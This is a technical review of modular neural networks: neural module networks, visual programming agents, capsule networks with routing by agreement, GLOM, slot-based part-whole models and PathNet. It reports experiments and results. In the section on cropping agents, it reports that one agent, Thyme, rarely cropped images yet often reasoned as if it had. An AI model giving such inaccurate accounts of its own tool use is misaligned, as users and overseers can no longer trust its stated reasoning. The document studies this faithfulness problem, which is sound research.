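Other researchers have checked only the whole network's final answers, testing it on new combinations of familiar things. The ability to handle such combinations, called systematic generalisation, is indirect evidence about faithfulness, since a module that has learned a job specific to the modules it usually works with should fail when combined with others.

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) made a data set called SQOOP for this purpose. Each image contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each character appears on the left-hand side of a question with only one partner, so training covers 144 questions and the test uses the other 4,896. Every version has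 a million training examples, so a network can't fail simply because it saw too few pictures.

The experiments used three modules, connected in different ways. In the tree layout, one module receives the image and the word for the first character, another receives the image and the word for the second, and the third combines their outputs using the relation. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next.

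The tree answered almost every new question correctly. The chain did barely better than guessing, though it had little difficulty when training included every question. Of two networks without separate modules, MAC was wrong on 13.7% of the new questions and FiLM on 34.7%.

The tree and the chain used the same kind of module, but only the tree kept the modules' jobs separate, and it did so through its wiring rather than its training. In the tree, the module for "A" never receives the word for the other character or the output of that character's module, so it can't learn a rule that applies only to "A" with "B". In the chain, the second module receives the first one's output and can learn such a rule.

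### When the layout has to be learned

People who knew the task chose the tree layout. Bahdanau and colleagues then trained the network to select between the tree and the chain by learning a probability for each along with the modules. The table gives results on the hardest version of SQOOP for two module designs from earlier work.

| Module design | Initial probability of the tree | Final probability | Errors on new questions |
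|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

When the tree layout started with a probability of 10%, training moved away from it, because the chain could also answer the training questions. A realistic task has a huge number of possible layouts, so the right one would start with a probability far below 10%.

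In another experiment, the tree was fixed but each module learned which words of the question to use. The error on the hardest version averaged 27.2% and varied widely between runs. The successful runs were those where one module concentrated on the first character and another on the second. When each character was paired with two others in training instead of one, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect. This small increase in variety was enough to make the intended division of labour work, but SQOOP has only one kind of question, and such variety is much harder to guarantee in real data.

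### Correct programs with modules that don't fit

Good results on SQOOP did not carry over to longer questions. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CLEVR and then tested them on questions that combined CLEVR's phrases in new ways. One question was how many objects were either cubes or cylinders as big as the red one. CLEVR has questions with "or" and questions about matching sizes, but none that combine them this way.

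Bahdanau and colleagues gave one module network the correct program for every question, but it answered only 44.8% of the questions of this type correctly. Its modules passed one another large blocks of features, and the researchers suspected that this let each module adapt too closely to the modules it usually worked with. They built a version whose modules passed on only a short list of numbers, the highest value of each feature across the image. With the same programs, this version answered 91.5% correctly.

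A person can't lay such a list over a picture, so modules that recombine well may still be unreadable. The modules in the improved network also share their main image filters and differ only in how their names and inputs adjust those filters. If a module is defined as a part with its own parameters, these modules are less separate than the ones they outperformed.

Learning the program was again a weak point. When the improved network used programs from a learned generator, its score on the same questions fell from 91.5% to 64.9%. On questions that combined "and" with a position and a matching property, it fell from 86.3% to 32.5%. Further training on 36 examples of each new type, with their programs, brought the score on these questions back to 87.8%. Without the programs, it reached only 40.8%, because the generator gave the right program such a low probability that it never came up during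 trial-and-error training.

### How finely to divide a network

D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, asked how broad a module's job should be. They always supplied the correct layout and compared three options: one module for every sub-task, one for each group of related sub-tasks (all colours, for example), and a single module for everything. They tested each option at every stage of the network, including the image encoder, which turns the picture into features before the named modules run. Most module networks have only one encoder.

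The main test used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, and training covered only some of the 450 possible combinations. All the networks were close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations, but much less accurate on new ones when training had covered few. Networks with a separate module for each group of sub-tasks did best, by about 15 points in some cases, and the division helped most in the image encoder. Networks with a separate module for every sub-task did worse. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not help.

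D'Amario and colleagues leave open why this works. A plausible reason is that an encoder used only for colour questions doesn't need to keep information about shape, so it is less likely to link colour and shape.

They then applied the idea to the improved network from *CLOSURE*, using a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Giving each group its own encoder raised accuracy on the new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two shapes were equal. A pilot experiment also suggested that the finer division could do harm when the layouts were new rather than the objects. The best module size therefore seems to depend on what kind of novelty the designer expects.

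Modular networks can also need extra training examples to generalise. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) combined such examples with separate modules for processes such as perception and navigation. Exact-match accuracy rose by 70% and 40% on two instruction-following tests where earlier networks had brought no improvement. They still describe systematic generalisation as very difficult, even on an artificial task.

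### Programs that language models write

The ready-made modules in VisProg and ViperGPT each keep their own task but can perform it badly. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* reports a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three data sets, in which the vision modules caused most of the errors and the programs caused very few. In one example, the program correctly included the question of whether a laptop was made of plastic, but the question-answering module wrongly scored "no" at 0.69 and "yes" at 0.30.

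A similar pattern appears in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), which tested models that take a diagram of connected points and write a program to answer a question about it. Of the 506 programs Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote, 101 gave a wrong answer. Fifty of these contained a list of connections that could be checked against the diagram. In 37 of them, the list was wrong but the program's computation on it was correct. Three had a correct list and a wrong computation, and ten had both faults.

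Programs can also be wrong without much effect on the answers. *GeoScope* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about very large overhead images. Its developers judged 60 of its counting programs by hand and found only 27 acceptable. A typical faulty program reduced "the parking lot in the lower right" to "the lower right". The system answered 41% of questions correctly when the program was acceptable and 42% when it was faulty. Replacing the programs with hand-written ones for the 30 counting questions from the test set left the number of correct answers unchanged at 11. The modules, not the layout, were probably limiting accuracy here, and a simplified program may even help because it has fewer steps that can fail.

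Individual modules may also matter less than they appear to. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) found that ViperGPT kept about 84–87% of its performance without BLIP-2, the vision model that had seemed to account for most of that performance. This is good for reliability, but it makes a program's call to BLIP-2 weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

Newer agents can look at the whole image as well as use tools, so whether their answers depend on the tools' outputs has to be tested separately. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) therefore requires a visual step to have a causal effect on the answer and to contain enough information to reach it. Module-wise faithfulness, as measured by Subramanian and colleagues, doesn't directly cover either requirement, since a module can produce the correct output without the rest of the system using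 it.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that answer questions about small objects in a picture by cropping it. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether any of the crops clearly showed something the question mentioned, which is a lenient standard. The table gives shares of all questions in V*, a visual search test.

| Agent | Correct answer | Correct answer and a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|
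| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% |

Thyme scored so low mainly because it seldom cropped the image, though it often reasoned as if it had. Hou and colleagues trained their own agent, CodeV, with rewards for useful crops as well as correct answers. It matched DeepEyes in accuracy and made many more relevant crops. On a harder test with larger images, however, CodeV answered correctly 71.3% of the time but produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop only 13.3% of the time.

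They also replaced every crop with random noise. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 90.1% of cases, but its answer changed in only 8.0%, compared with 5.8% for DeepEyes and 2.1% for Pixel-Reasoner. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV really relies on its tools. The changes in its reasoning support this, but its answers support it much less, because most of them stayed the same. These were small open models, and larger ones may behave differently.

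Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, attribute unfaithful tool use to training that rewards any tool use when the answer is right, and to tools that return an image without indicating whether it is useful. They first had a separate model judge each cropped image and passed its verdict to existing agents without retraining them. One agent, Thyme, improved on all six tests, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Another, DeepEyes, improved on four and got worse on two. The researchers then trained an agent to judge its own crops and discard the unhelpful ones, with a tool reward proportional to the share that helped. This agent used its tools more faithfully, with similar or better accuracy. But because the same model makes and judges the crops, it may approve a crop of an object it mistook for the target.

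## Capsule networks and the search for parts and wholes

A capsule network receives only an image, and has to work out which parts the image contains and how they combine into larger objects. In a neural module network, by contrast, the words of the question supply names for the modules and the layout fixes how they connect. The designers of capsule networks hoped that each capsule would come to represent one kind of object or part. If that happened, a person could read the network's representation of an image as a diagram of parts and wholes.

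### Presence and pose

An ordinary neuron outputs one number, which can show how strongly a feature is present but not much else. A capsule outputs a vector of several numbers. In Sabour and colleagues' design, the vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that the object is in the image. Its direction represents the object's pose (position, size and orientation) and properties such as thickness or slant. If a handwritten 3 tilts, its capsule's vector should change direction but stay the same length.

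Pose is useful because the way a part fits into a whole doesn't depend on the viewpoint. A nose has the same place in a face whether the face is upright or tilted, so a single matrix can convert the pose of any nose into the pose of its face. A network that has learned this matrix from upright faces should also recognise tilted ones. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, apply the same small filters at every position. This lets them handle shifts, but they need more filters or more training examples to handle rotations and changes of size.

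The design assumes that each place in the image contains at most one object of a given type. For example, the digit network described below can't represent two 3s in one picture.

### Routing by agreement

The same parts can often belong to different wholes. *An Efficient Agreement Mechanism in CapsNets By Pairwise Product* (2020) gives the example of a triangle and a rectangle, which could form either a house or a sailboat. The lower capsules that detect these shapes each predict a pose for the house and a pose for the sailboat. If their predictions match for the house but not for the sailboat, the picture probably shows a house.

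Sabour and colleagues turned this into a procedure called routing by agreement. For lower capsule *i* with output *u*ᵢ, and each possible parent *j* in the layer above, it works as follows:

1. The lower capsule makes a prediction, or vote, for the parent's output, using a learned matrix: *û*ᵢⱼ = *W*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ.
2. A coupling sets how much of the vote counts: *c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ). Every *b* starts at zero, so all the couplings start equal.
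3. The parent adds up its weighted votes: *s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*û*ᵢⱼ.
4. A "squashing" function brings the length below 1 without changing the direction: *v*ⱼ = |*s*ⱼ|² / (1 + |*s*ⱼ|²) × *s*ⱼ / |*s*ⱼ|.
5. The scalar product of vote and output measures their agreement, and the procedure adds it to *b*ᵢⱼ. It then returns to step 2.

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds of routing. Training sets the matrices *W*, which then stay fixed, while routing recalculates the couplings for every image. The couplings from one lower capsule add up to 1, so a stronger link to one parent means weaker links to the others.

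### A worked routing example

In a simple example, two lower capsules have two possible parents, A and B. Both lower capsules vote (1, 0) for A. For B, one votes (0, 1) and the other votes (0, −1).

In the first round, every coupling is 0.5. The weighted votes for A add up to (1, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0). The votes for B cancel, so its output is zero. Both lower capsules therefore have an agreement of 0.5 with A and zero with B. In the second round, each coupling to A becomes e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or 0.62.

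| Round | Each coupling to A | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |

A is well ahead after the first round, before any coupling has changed, because matching votes add up and opposite votes cancel. The later rounds only widen the gap. This makes it less surprising that networks in several of the experiments below did as well or better with all couplings fixed at equal values.

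### The digit network

The original network, usually called CapsNet, takes images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its first layer is an ordinary convolutional layer with 256 filters, each 9 by 9 pixels. The next layer has 1,152 lower capsules, with 32 types at each position of a six-by-six grid, and the layer after that has ten digit capsules. Routing happens only between these two capsule layers. Each of the 11,520 pairs of capsules has its own matrix, which turns the lower capsule's eight numbers into a vote of 16 numbers. Together these matrices hold about 1.5 million of the network's 8.2 million parameters.

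Training acts on the lengths of the digit capsules. The loss for digit *k* is

*L*ₖ = *T*ₖ max(0, 0.9 − |*v*ₖ|)² + 0.5 (1 − *T*ₖ) max(0, |*v*ₖ| − 0.1)²

where *T*ₖ is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it isn't. The capsule for the right digit has to reach a length of 0.9, and the others have to stay below 0.1. A smaller second loss comes from a decoder, a network that redraws the image from the correct digit's capsule while the other nine are set to zero. The capsule can help with this only if its numbers describe how the digit was written.

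The labels therefore determine what each digit capsule represents. Nothing comparable determines which parts the 1,152 lower capsules represent, or whether they represent parts at all.

### Early results

On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, CapsNet misclassified 0.25% of the test images, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. Sabour and colleagues also trained both types of network on digits that varied only in position, then tested them on affNIST, where the digits are slightly rotated, slanted or resized. CapsNet classified 79% correctly and the convolutional network 66%, although the two were equally accurate on ordinary digits. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, CapsNet had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for the convolutional network.

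They also changed one number at a time in a digit capsule, in small steps, and had the decoder redraw the digit after each step. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled stroke thickness or slant, and some affected only one feature, such as the tail of a 2 or the loop of a 6. So a person could interpret some of the numbers in a digit capsule. The test didn't cover the lower capsules, which should represent the digit's parts.

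The evidence for routing was weaker. A single round leaves all the couplings equal, so it is equivalent to no routing. On MNIST, using three rounds instead of one lowered the error from 0.29% to 0.25% when training included the reconstruction loss, but without that loss three rounds did no better than one (0.35% against 0.34%). Routing helped more with overlapping digits, lowering the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

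Colour photographs were harder. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a combination of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks applied to it. Sabour and colleagues thought this was partly because capsules work best when they can account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in photographs vary too much for that.

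### Matrix capsules

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst published a revised design in 2018, and *Limitation of Capsule Networks* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2019) describes it step by step. Each capsule has a four-by-four matrix for the object's pose and a separate number for whether the object is present, which the earlier design represented by the length of a vector.

The network treats routing as a clustering problem and solves it by expectation maximisation (EM). Each parent is the centre of a cluster of votes. One step calculates the mean and variance of the votes for each parent, and the other shifts each lower capsule's weight towards the parents whose clusters best fit its votes. A parent becomes active when enough votes lie close together. In the worked example, the votes for A have zero variance, while those for B have a variance of 1.

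### The parse-tree assumption

Sabour and colleagues compared the active capsules in an image to a parse tree, a diagram of how words form phrases and phrases form a sentence. Each active capsule would be a node, coupled most strongly to the capsule for the whole it belongs to. A face would branch into eyes, nose and mouth.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether such trees appear. The idea assumes that an active capsule represents a particular thing in the image, whatever the viewpoint, and that couplings represent the relation of part to whole, so they should change with the image's contents.

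Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 architectures, 81 on handwritten digits and 40 on CIFAR10. The original CapsNet has one routing layer, so its tree of parts and wholes could only have two levels. These networks had between one and eight routing layers, so the deeper ones could represent parts of parts. They also used a different convolutional front end and a squashing function better suited to deep networks.

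To measure how much routing varies, they recorded a capsule's coupling to each of its *n* possible parents over all the validation images. The standard deviation of a coupling is zero if it never changes. They divided each standard deviation by that of an ideal router, which always chooses exactly one parent and chooses each equally often:

√((1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*))

For ten parents this is 0.3. The routing rate is the average of the resulting ratios, and it is 0 for fixed couplings and 1 for the ideal router. Multiplying the rate by *n* estimates how many parents a capsule actually chooses between.

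The table shows averages over ten trained copies of one network with five capsule layers. All ten copies reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits.

| Capsule layer | Capsules in use | Active per image | Routing rate | Estimated number of parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 of 16 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 11.2 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 5.6 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 3.5 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
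| 5 (digits) | 10.0 of 10 | 3.1 | – | – |

Mitterreiter and colleagues call the routing "almost static" because it selects among fewer than two parents, on average, for each capsule in the second and third layers. They conclude that the couplings do not describe the parts of each image.

However, the routing rate is 0.30 in both the first and third layers. The estimated number of parents is lower in the third mainly because few capsules in the layer above are still in use. A fixed route also isn't always a fault, since a part that occurs in only one kind of whole should always have the same parent.

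All 16 capsules in the first layer were active on every image. A capsule for loops should be inactive when the digit is a 1, so these capsules can't represent parts that some digits have and others lack. Without such parts, the higher layers can't build a tree of parts and wholes.

### Dead capsules

Mitterreiter and colleagues call a capsule dead if its output stays close to zero for every image. In the network above, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead. In their best digit network with five routing layers, one layer had 29 dead capsules out of 32. That network still classified 84% of affNIST images correctly. The information it used to tell ten digits apart had to pass through the three remaining capsules, so they can hardly have represented one part each.

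Capsules die because of a vanishing gradient. A vote is the product of a matrix *W* and an output *u*, so the gradient for *W* is proportional to *u* and the gradient for *u* is proportional to *W*. When both are tiny, their gradients are too small for either to recover, and capsules that died during training never became active again. This does not happen in the top layer, because the loss acts directly on the length of its vectors.

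Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023), in *Vanishing Activations*, also found dead capsules with three other kinds of routing, including EM. They trained networks with one to ten extra capsule layers on five image datasets and counted a capsule as dead if its average activation was 0.01 or less. Deeper networks had more dead capsules and usually lower accuracy. In a ten-layer network with EM routing, trained to distinguish ten dog breeds, many capsules were active after the first pass through the training images. After the fiftieth, all of them were dead, and the network was 11.9% accurate, barely better than guessing. Self-routing, in which a small trained network sets each capsule's couplings without using agreement, was affected least.

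### Scaling to larger images

On CIFAR10, a dataset of photographs, Mitterreiter and colleagues' best accuracy fell from 79% with two routing layers to 69% with four and 43% with six.

The number of matrices also grows very quickly with the size of the image and the number of classes. By their count, the original design needs 1.5 million routing parameters for MNIST but 44 billion for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A different front end can reduce this number, but the best capsule design they found in earlier work classified only 60% of ImageNet correctly, while the leading networks of other kinds reached about 91%.

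### Images from a different angle

To test the assumption about viewpoint, Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated, resized and shifted images, then correlated the lengths of each capsule's vectors before and after. If length represents presence, these changes shouldn't affect it, and the correlation should be 1. The correlation fell steadily in every layer below the top as the transformations became stronger.

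They repeated the test on the original CapsNet and got a similar result, but it is less damaging for that network. Each of its lower capsules receives only a small region of the image, and Sabour and colleagues intended the network to represent position by which of these capsules is active, so shifting a digit should change the capsules' lengths. This reasoning doesn't apply to rotation, or to the deeper networks, whose first capsules draw on the whole image.

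Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained versions with all couplings fixed at equal values. On affNIST, these did better than routing by agreement in all 21 architectures they list. They write that equal couplings also classify better on CIFAR10, but in their own results routing was ahead in 19 of 21 architectures and tied in the other two. Some of the deeper networks hardly learned without routing.

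### Which components help

If the parse tree is missing, something else must explain why CapsNet did well on affNIST. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Hu tested the components that set CapsNet apart from an ordinary network by changing them one at a time. The table shows accuracy without and with each component.

| Component | affNIST | Overlapping digits |
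|---|---|---|
| Routing by agreement, instead of equal couplings | 93.6% → 90.1% | 90.1% → 93.3% |
| A separate matrix for each lower capsule, instead of shared ones | 93.6% → 80.5% | 86.4% → 93.3% |
| Squashing | 80.4% → 93.6% | 87.2% → 93.3% |
| Redrawing the image from the correct capsule | 93.5% → 93.6% | 90.2% → 93.3% |
| CapsNet's loss on lengths, instead of a standard one | 94.7% → 93.6% | 91.2% → 93.3% |

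Routing and separate matrices, the two components most closely tied to the idea of parts voting for wholes, lowered accuracy on transformed digits but helped with overlapping ones. Gu and colleagues attribute this benefit mainly to the extra capacity of the separate matrices.

The original comparison also used a weak baseline. The convolutional network that scored 66% on affNIST had smaller filters than CapsNet and lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each filter's response over the whole image so that position matters less. Gu and colleagues tested a simple convolutional network with larger filters and global average pooling, and it reached 94.1% with 5.3 million parameters. CapsNet scored 79% with 13.5 million parameters, and matrix capsules with EM routing scored 93.1%.

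This network was much worse than CapsNet on overlapping digits. A different convolutional network beat CapsNet on that task, by 97.1% to 95.2%, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single network won on every task.

Gu and colleagues' last test concerned the readable numbers inside digit capsules. They scored how far the effect of a change, such as rotating the digit, was concentrated in a few of a capsule's numbers. For rotation, CapsNet scored 0.003 and a network without routing scored 0.033. They call the second network convolutional but also describe it as equivalent to CapsNet without routing. It groups its outputs into one vector per digit, squashes the vectors and redraws the image from the correct digit's vector. The result therefore counts against routing and, if anything, in favour of the other defining features of capsules.

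### An input and its negative

Peer and colleagues proved that, under common forms of routing, a capsule network gives the same answer for an input and its negative. If the outputs of both lower capsules in the worked example change sign, the votes for A become (−1, 0) and the two votes for B swap places. The agreements and couplings stay the same. A's output points the other way, but its length, which decides the class, is still 0.69.

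The proof covers any number of capsule layers of any size. It also covers EM routing, where the pose matrix changes sign but the separate number for presence does not. The problem doesn't arise in CapsNet itself, because its first capsules never contain negative numbers, but it can affect every capsule layer after the first. Adding a learned constant, or bias, to each parent's total (or to each vote in EM routing) fixes the problem.

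Peer and colleagues confirmed this on a trivial task, deciding whether a number is negative. None of the 600 networks without the bias did better than chance, while those with it were highly accurate. The bias also made deeper networks trainable. With five layers of routing by agreement, accuracy on MNIST was 9.8% without it and 99.3% with it. But a third layer raised accuracy only slightly, on three of the four sets of images, and none gained from more than three layers. On smallNORB, a set of toys photographed from many angles, accuracy with the bias fell from 91.0% with two layers to 82.5% with six.

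### Capsules without labels

In *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better*, Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo (2018) trained CapsNet without labels, only to reconstruct its input. The decoder received the output of every capsule, because there was no label to pick out the correct one. The network reconstructed digits well, but every capsule contributed a little to every image, and removing any one of them made little difference. The couplings no longer favoured particular capsules. The specialisation in CapsNet had apparently come from the labels, which the middle layers of a deeper network would not have.

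Rawlinson and colleagues restored specialisation in a network of 16 capsules by suppressing, for each image, nearly all except the few with the strongest couplings. They also boosted capsules that were rarely active, so that the same handful weren't selected every time. Individual capsules then represented related shapes, although a single capsule could morph a 3 into a 5, because the network was trained without labels marking these as different digits.

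Their headline result, 90% accuracy on affNIST against CapsNet's 79%, depended on a classifier trained on affNIST. The capsules, whose outputs the classifier used, had trained only on ordinary digits. With a classifier trained on ordinary digits instead, accuracy was 17%.

In other experiments, capsules specialised without labels. *3D Point Capsule Networks* (2018) describes a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes, with each capsule covering one local region. These regions did not always match the parts that people would mark. When a simpler layer replaced routing, the capsules spread over the whole shape, so here routing did seem to help. In *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019), single capsules also learned to generate particular objects without labels. The evidence in both cases is mostly pictures of a few capsules, which makes it hard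 to compare with Rawlinson and colleagues' result. Capsules don't seem to need labels to specialise, but something has to make them differ, whether the data, the training method or a limit on how many can be active.

### Finding the parts

In most of these tests, researchers infer what capsules represent from their behaviour, because photographs rarely have labelled parts. Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, generated images in which they knew every part. Lines form characters and characters form words, and each has a recorded position, size and rotation. This let them separate the task of finding parts in an image from that of assembling known parts into wholes.

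CapsNet needed many more examples than a modern convolutional network to classify objects from images. Levi and van der Wilk then trained another network to find the parts, and gave its internal description of them to both classifiers. Both improved greatly and performed about equally well. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in identifying parts from pixels, and its routing gave no advantage in identifying wholes from parts.

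A set transformer was the best method for assembling parts. It uses self-attention, the mechanism in today's language models that lets each element of an input draw on the others. With two or more layers, its error was less than a tenth of the error of any other method tested. The comparison did not include CapsNet, but the result suggests that a general mechanism can combine parts very well once it has them.

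Levi and van der Wilk see this as a reason for hope, because if capsule networks never found the parts efficiently, their disappointing results are weak evidence about whether parts and wholes would be useful to a network that did.

### The idea and its implementations

Defenders of capsules can fairly object that most of this evidence concerns one way of building them. Sabour and colleagues wrote that there were many possible implementations and that they wanted only to show that a simple one worked. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that CapsNet is "not a sufficient implementation of the capsule idea", and point out that capsules have no formal definition. This protects the idea from refutation but also makes success hard to define.

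Later designs tried to fix the weakness in finding parts. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), Kosiorek and colleagues, among them Sabour and Hinton, separated finding parts from combining them into objects. The first stage finds small templates in the image and reconstructs the image from them, so its capsules have to represent visible pieces. The second stage predicts the poses of those pieces from a few object capsules. Standard neural networks make the predictions, without repeated routing. Trained without labels, the system sorted MNIST digits with 98.7% accuracy, but it did poorly on CIFAR10 because it couldn't model backgrounds.

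*Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) presents FlowCapsules as an improvement on earlier capsule networks, which struggled with background and texture. It also argues that capsules are more interpretable than ordinary networks because their neurons encode specific information, and that they are inherently robust to adversarial attacks (small changes made to an image to fool a network). Neither claim can be assumed to hold for capsules in general. CapsNet's digit capsules support the first claim, but its lower layers do not. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite evidence against the second, from two studies in which capsule networks were as easy to fool as convolutional ones.

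Work on routing also continues. *MSPCaps* (2025) describes a network that takes features at several scales from a ResNet, a standard deep convolutional design, and combines the capsules whose predictions agree most across scales. The ResNet's stronger features address the weakness Levi and van der Wilk found, but they don't by themselves make the capsules represent parts.

### GLOM

Hinton's 2021 proposal, GLOM, drops routing. It divides an image into many small locations and gives each one a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. At a location on someone's nose, one vector might describe the nose, the next the face and the next the whole person. Each vector adjusts to the levels above and below it and to the same level at nearby locations. If this works, every location on the face ends up with nearly the same vector at the face level. Hinton called such a region an island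 of agreement, and the islands at different levels would form the parse tree.

CapsNet reserves a capsule with its own matrices for each object. GLOM instead uses the same weights for noses and wheels, and represents parts only as patterns in the activations. A working GLOM might therefore produce a readable tree without containing a nose module that anyone could remove and study.

Nobody has yet shown this on a large scale. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, write that an implementation has remained elusive. They criticise capsule routing because it has to match every part to its parent among all the possible wholes, the assignments become noisier from layer to layer, and the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical. In their own earlier attempt at GLOM, the internal representations similarly collapsed when they trained it to classify images. Their new proposal encodes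 the relation between a part and its whole as a fixed angle between two vectors, but they leave the measurements to a later paper.

### Parts in slot-based networks

Many researchers interested in objects now use slots, a small set of vectors that compete to explain regions of an image. Unlike a digit capsule, a slot has no fixed type and can represent a dog in one picture and a chair in another. Most slot-based networks produce a flat list of objects. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level in two ways. One version finds objects and then divides each into parts, and the other finds parts and then groups them into objects.

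They checked the results against photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects, using much the same overlap test that Subramanian and colleagues used for boxes. The first version found 2.2% of the parts and the second found 1.7%. When a network found both a part and its object, it linked them correctly 96% to 98% of the time, but such cases covered fewer than 1% of the outlined parts.

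The slots were still somewhat useful for answering questions about pictures. Accuracy was 47.5% with a flat list of seven objects, 48.4% with objects and parts together, and 48.6% with parts alone, even though these matched few of the parts that people had marked. The original image features, not grouped into slots, did best at 49.3%.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained their slots to reconstruct image features, and they suggest that this loss does not determine how an image is divided into parts. A chair can be treated as one object, as a back, a seat and four legs, or as dozens of separate surfaces, and a network may be able to reconstruct the picture from any of these.

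## PathNet and the reuse of modules across tasks

PathNet, unlike neural module networks and capsule networks, is meant to learn several tasks one after another. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. As *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018) explains, a network that learns one task and then trains on a second forgets how to perform the first. The second round of training changes weights that the first task needed. One remedy, which PathNet uses, is to dedicate part of the network to each task. PathNet also allows later tasks to use the parts dedicated to earlier ones.

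### How a pathway evolves

In the digit experiments, PathNet has three layers of ten modules. A pathway lists up to three active modules in each layer, and only those modules run. The network adds their outputs element by element within each layer and passes the sum to every active module in the next. Each task has its own output layer.

A three-by-three matrix of integers from 1 to 10 encodes the pathway. For example, the rows (2, 5, 9), (1, 1, 7) and (4, 6, 10) activate three modules in the first layer, two in the second (because 1 appears twice) and three in the third. Each task is to tell two digits apart, such as 5 and 6, in images with heavy noise. Training works as follows:

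1. Create 64 random pathways.
2. Pick two at random and train each on 50 batches of 16 images. Gradient descent changes only the modules on the pathway.
3. Score each pathway by the share of images it classified correctly during this training.
4. Replace the worse pathway with a copy of the better one, then mutate the copy. Each of its nine integers has a one-in-nine chance of shifting by up to 2 in either direction.
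5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until accuracy reaches 99.8%.
6. Freeze the modules on the best pathway and reset all the others to their random starting values.
7. Create 64 new random pathways and repeat steps 2 to 5 for task B. These pathways can include frozen modules, but training no longer changes them.

Step 4 copies the list of modules, not their weights. Two pathways that include the same module share its weights, so training one pathway also changes the other.

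Each layer has 10 ways to choose one module, 45 ways to choose two and 120 ways to choose three, or 175 in all, so three layers give 175³ = 5,359,375 pathways. An average run tested only about 334, counting repeats, with two pathways in each of 167 generations across both tasks. This can be enough because every test also trains modules that many other pathways use. But a pathway may then win because its modules have had more training, not because they suit the task better. Similar feedback can cause collapse in learned routers.

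The version for video games has four layers with up to four active modules in each, and tests 64 pathways in parallel. During task B, the whole frozen pathway stays active alongside the evolving one, whether or not evolution selects its modules.

### Transfer results

Fernando and colleagues compared PathNet with two controls, each with a single fixed pathway of the maximum size. One learned the second task from scratch, and the other learned it by further training the weights from the first task (fine-tuning).

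| Test | Measure | From scratch | Fine-tuning | PathNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digit tasks | Generations needed (lower is better) | 195 | 229 | 167 |
| 36 pairs of Atari games | Relative score (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 6 pairs of Labyrinth levels | Relative score (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

The digit figures are totals for both tasks, so PathNet could also gain by learning the first task faster. For the games, Fernando and colleagues divided PathNet's average score over all of training by that of the network learning from scratch, and called this ratio a speedup.

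In both sets of games, a single pair raised PathNet's average considerably. After learning River Raid, PathNet scored 6.86 on Robotank, compared with 4.75 for fine-tuning. Without this pair, the Atari average falls to about 1.17 for PathNet and 1.05 for fine-tuning. PathNet still did better than fine-tuning on 23 of the 36 Atari pairs. In Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional games, PathNet scored 2.95 on one pair and averaged 0.93 on the other five, slightly below fine-tuning's average of 0.98 on those five.

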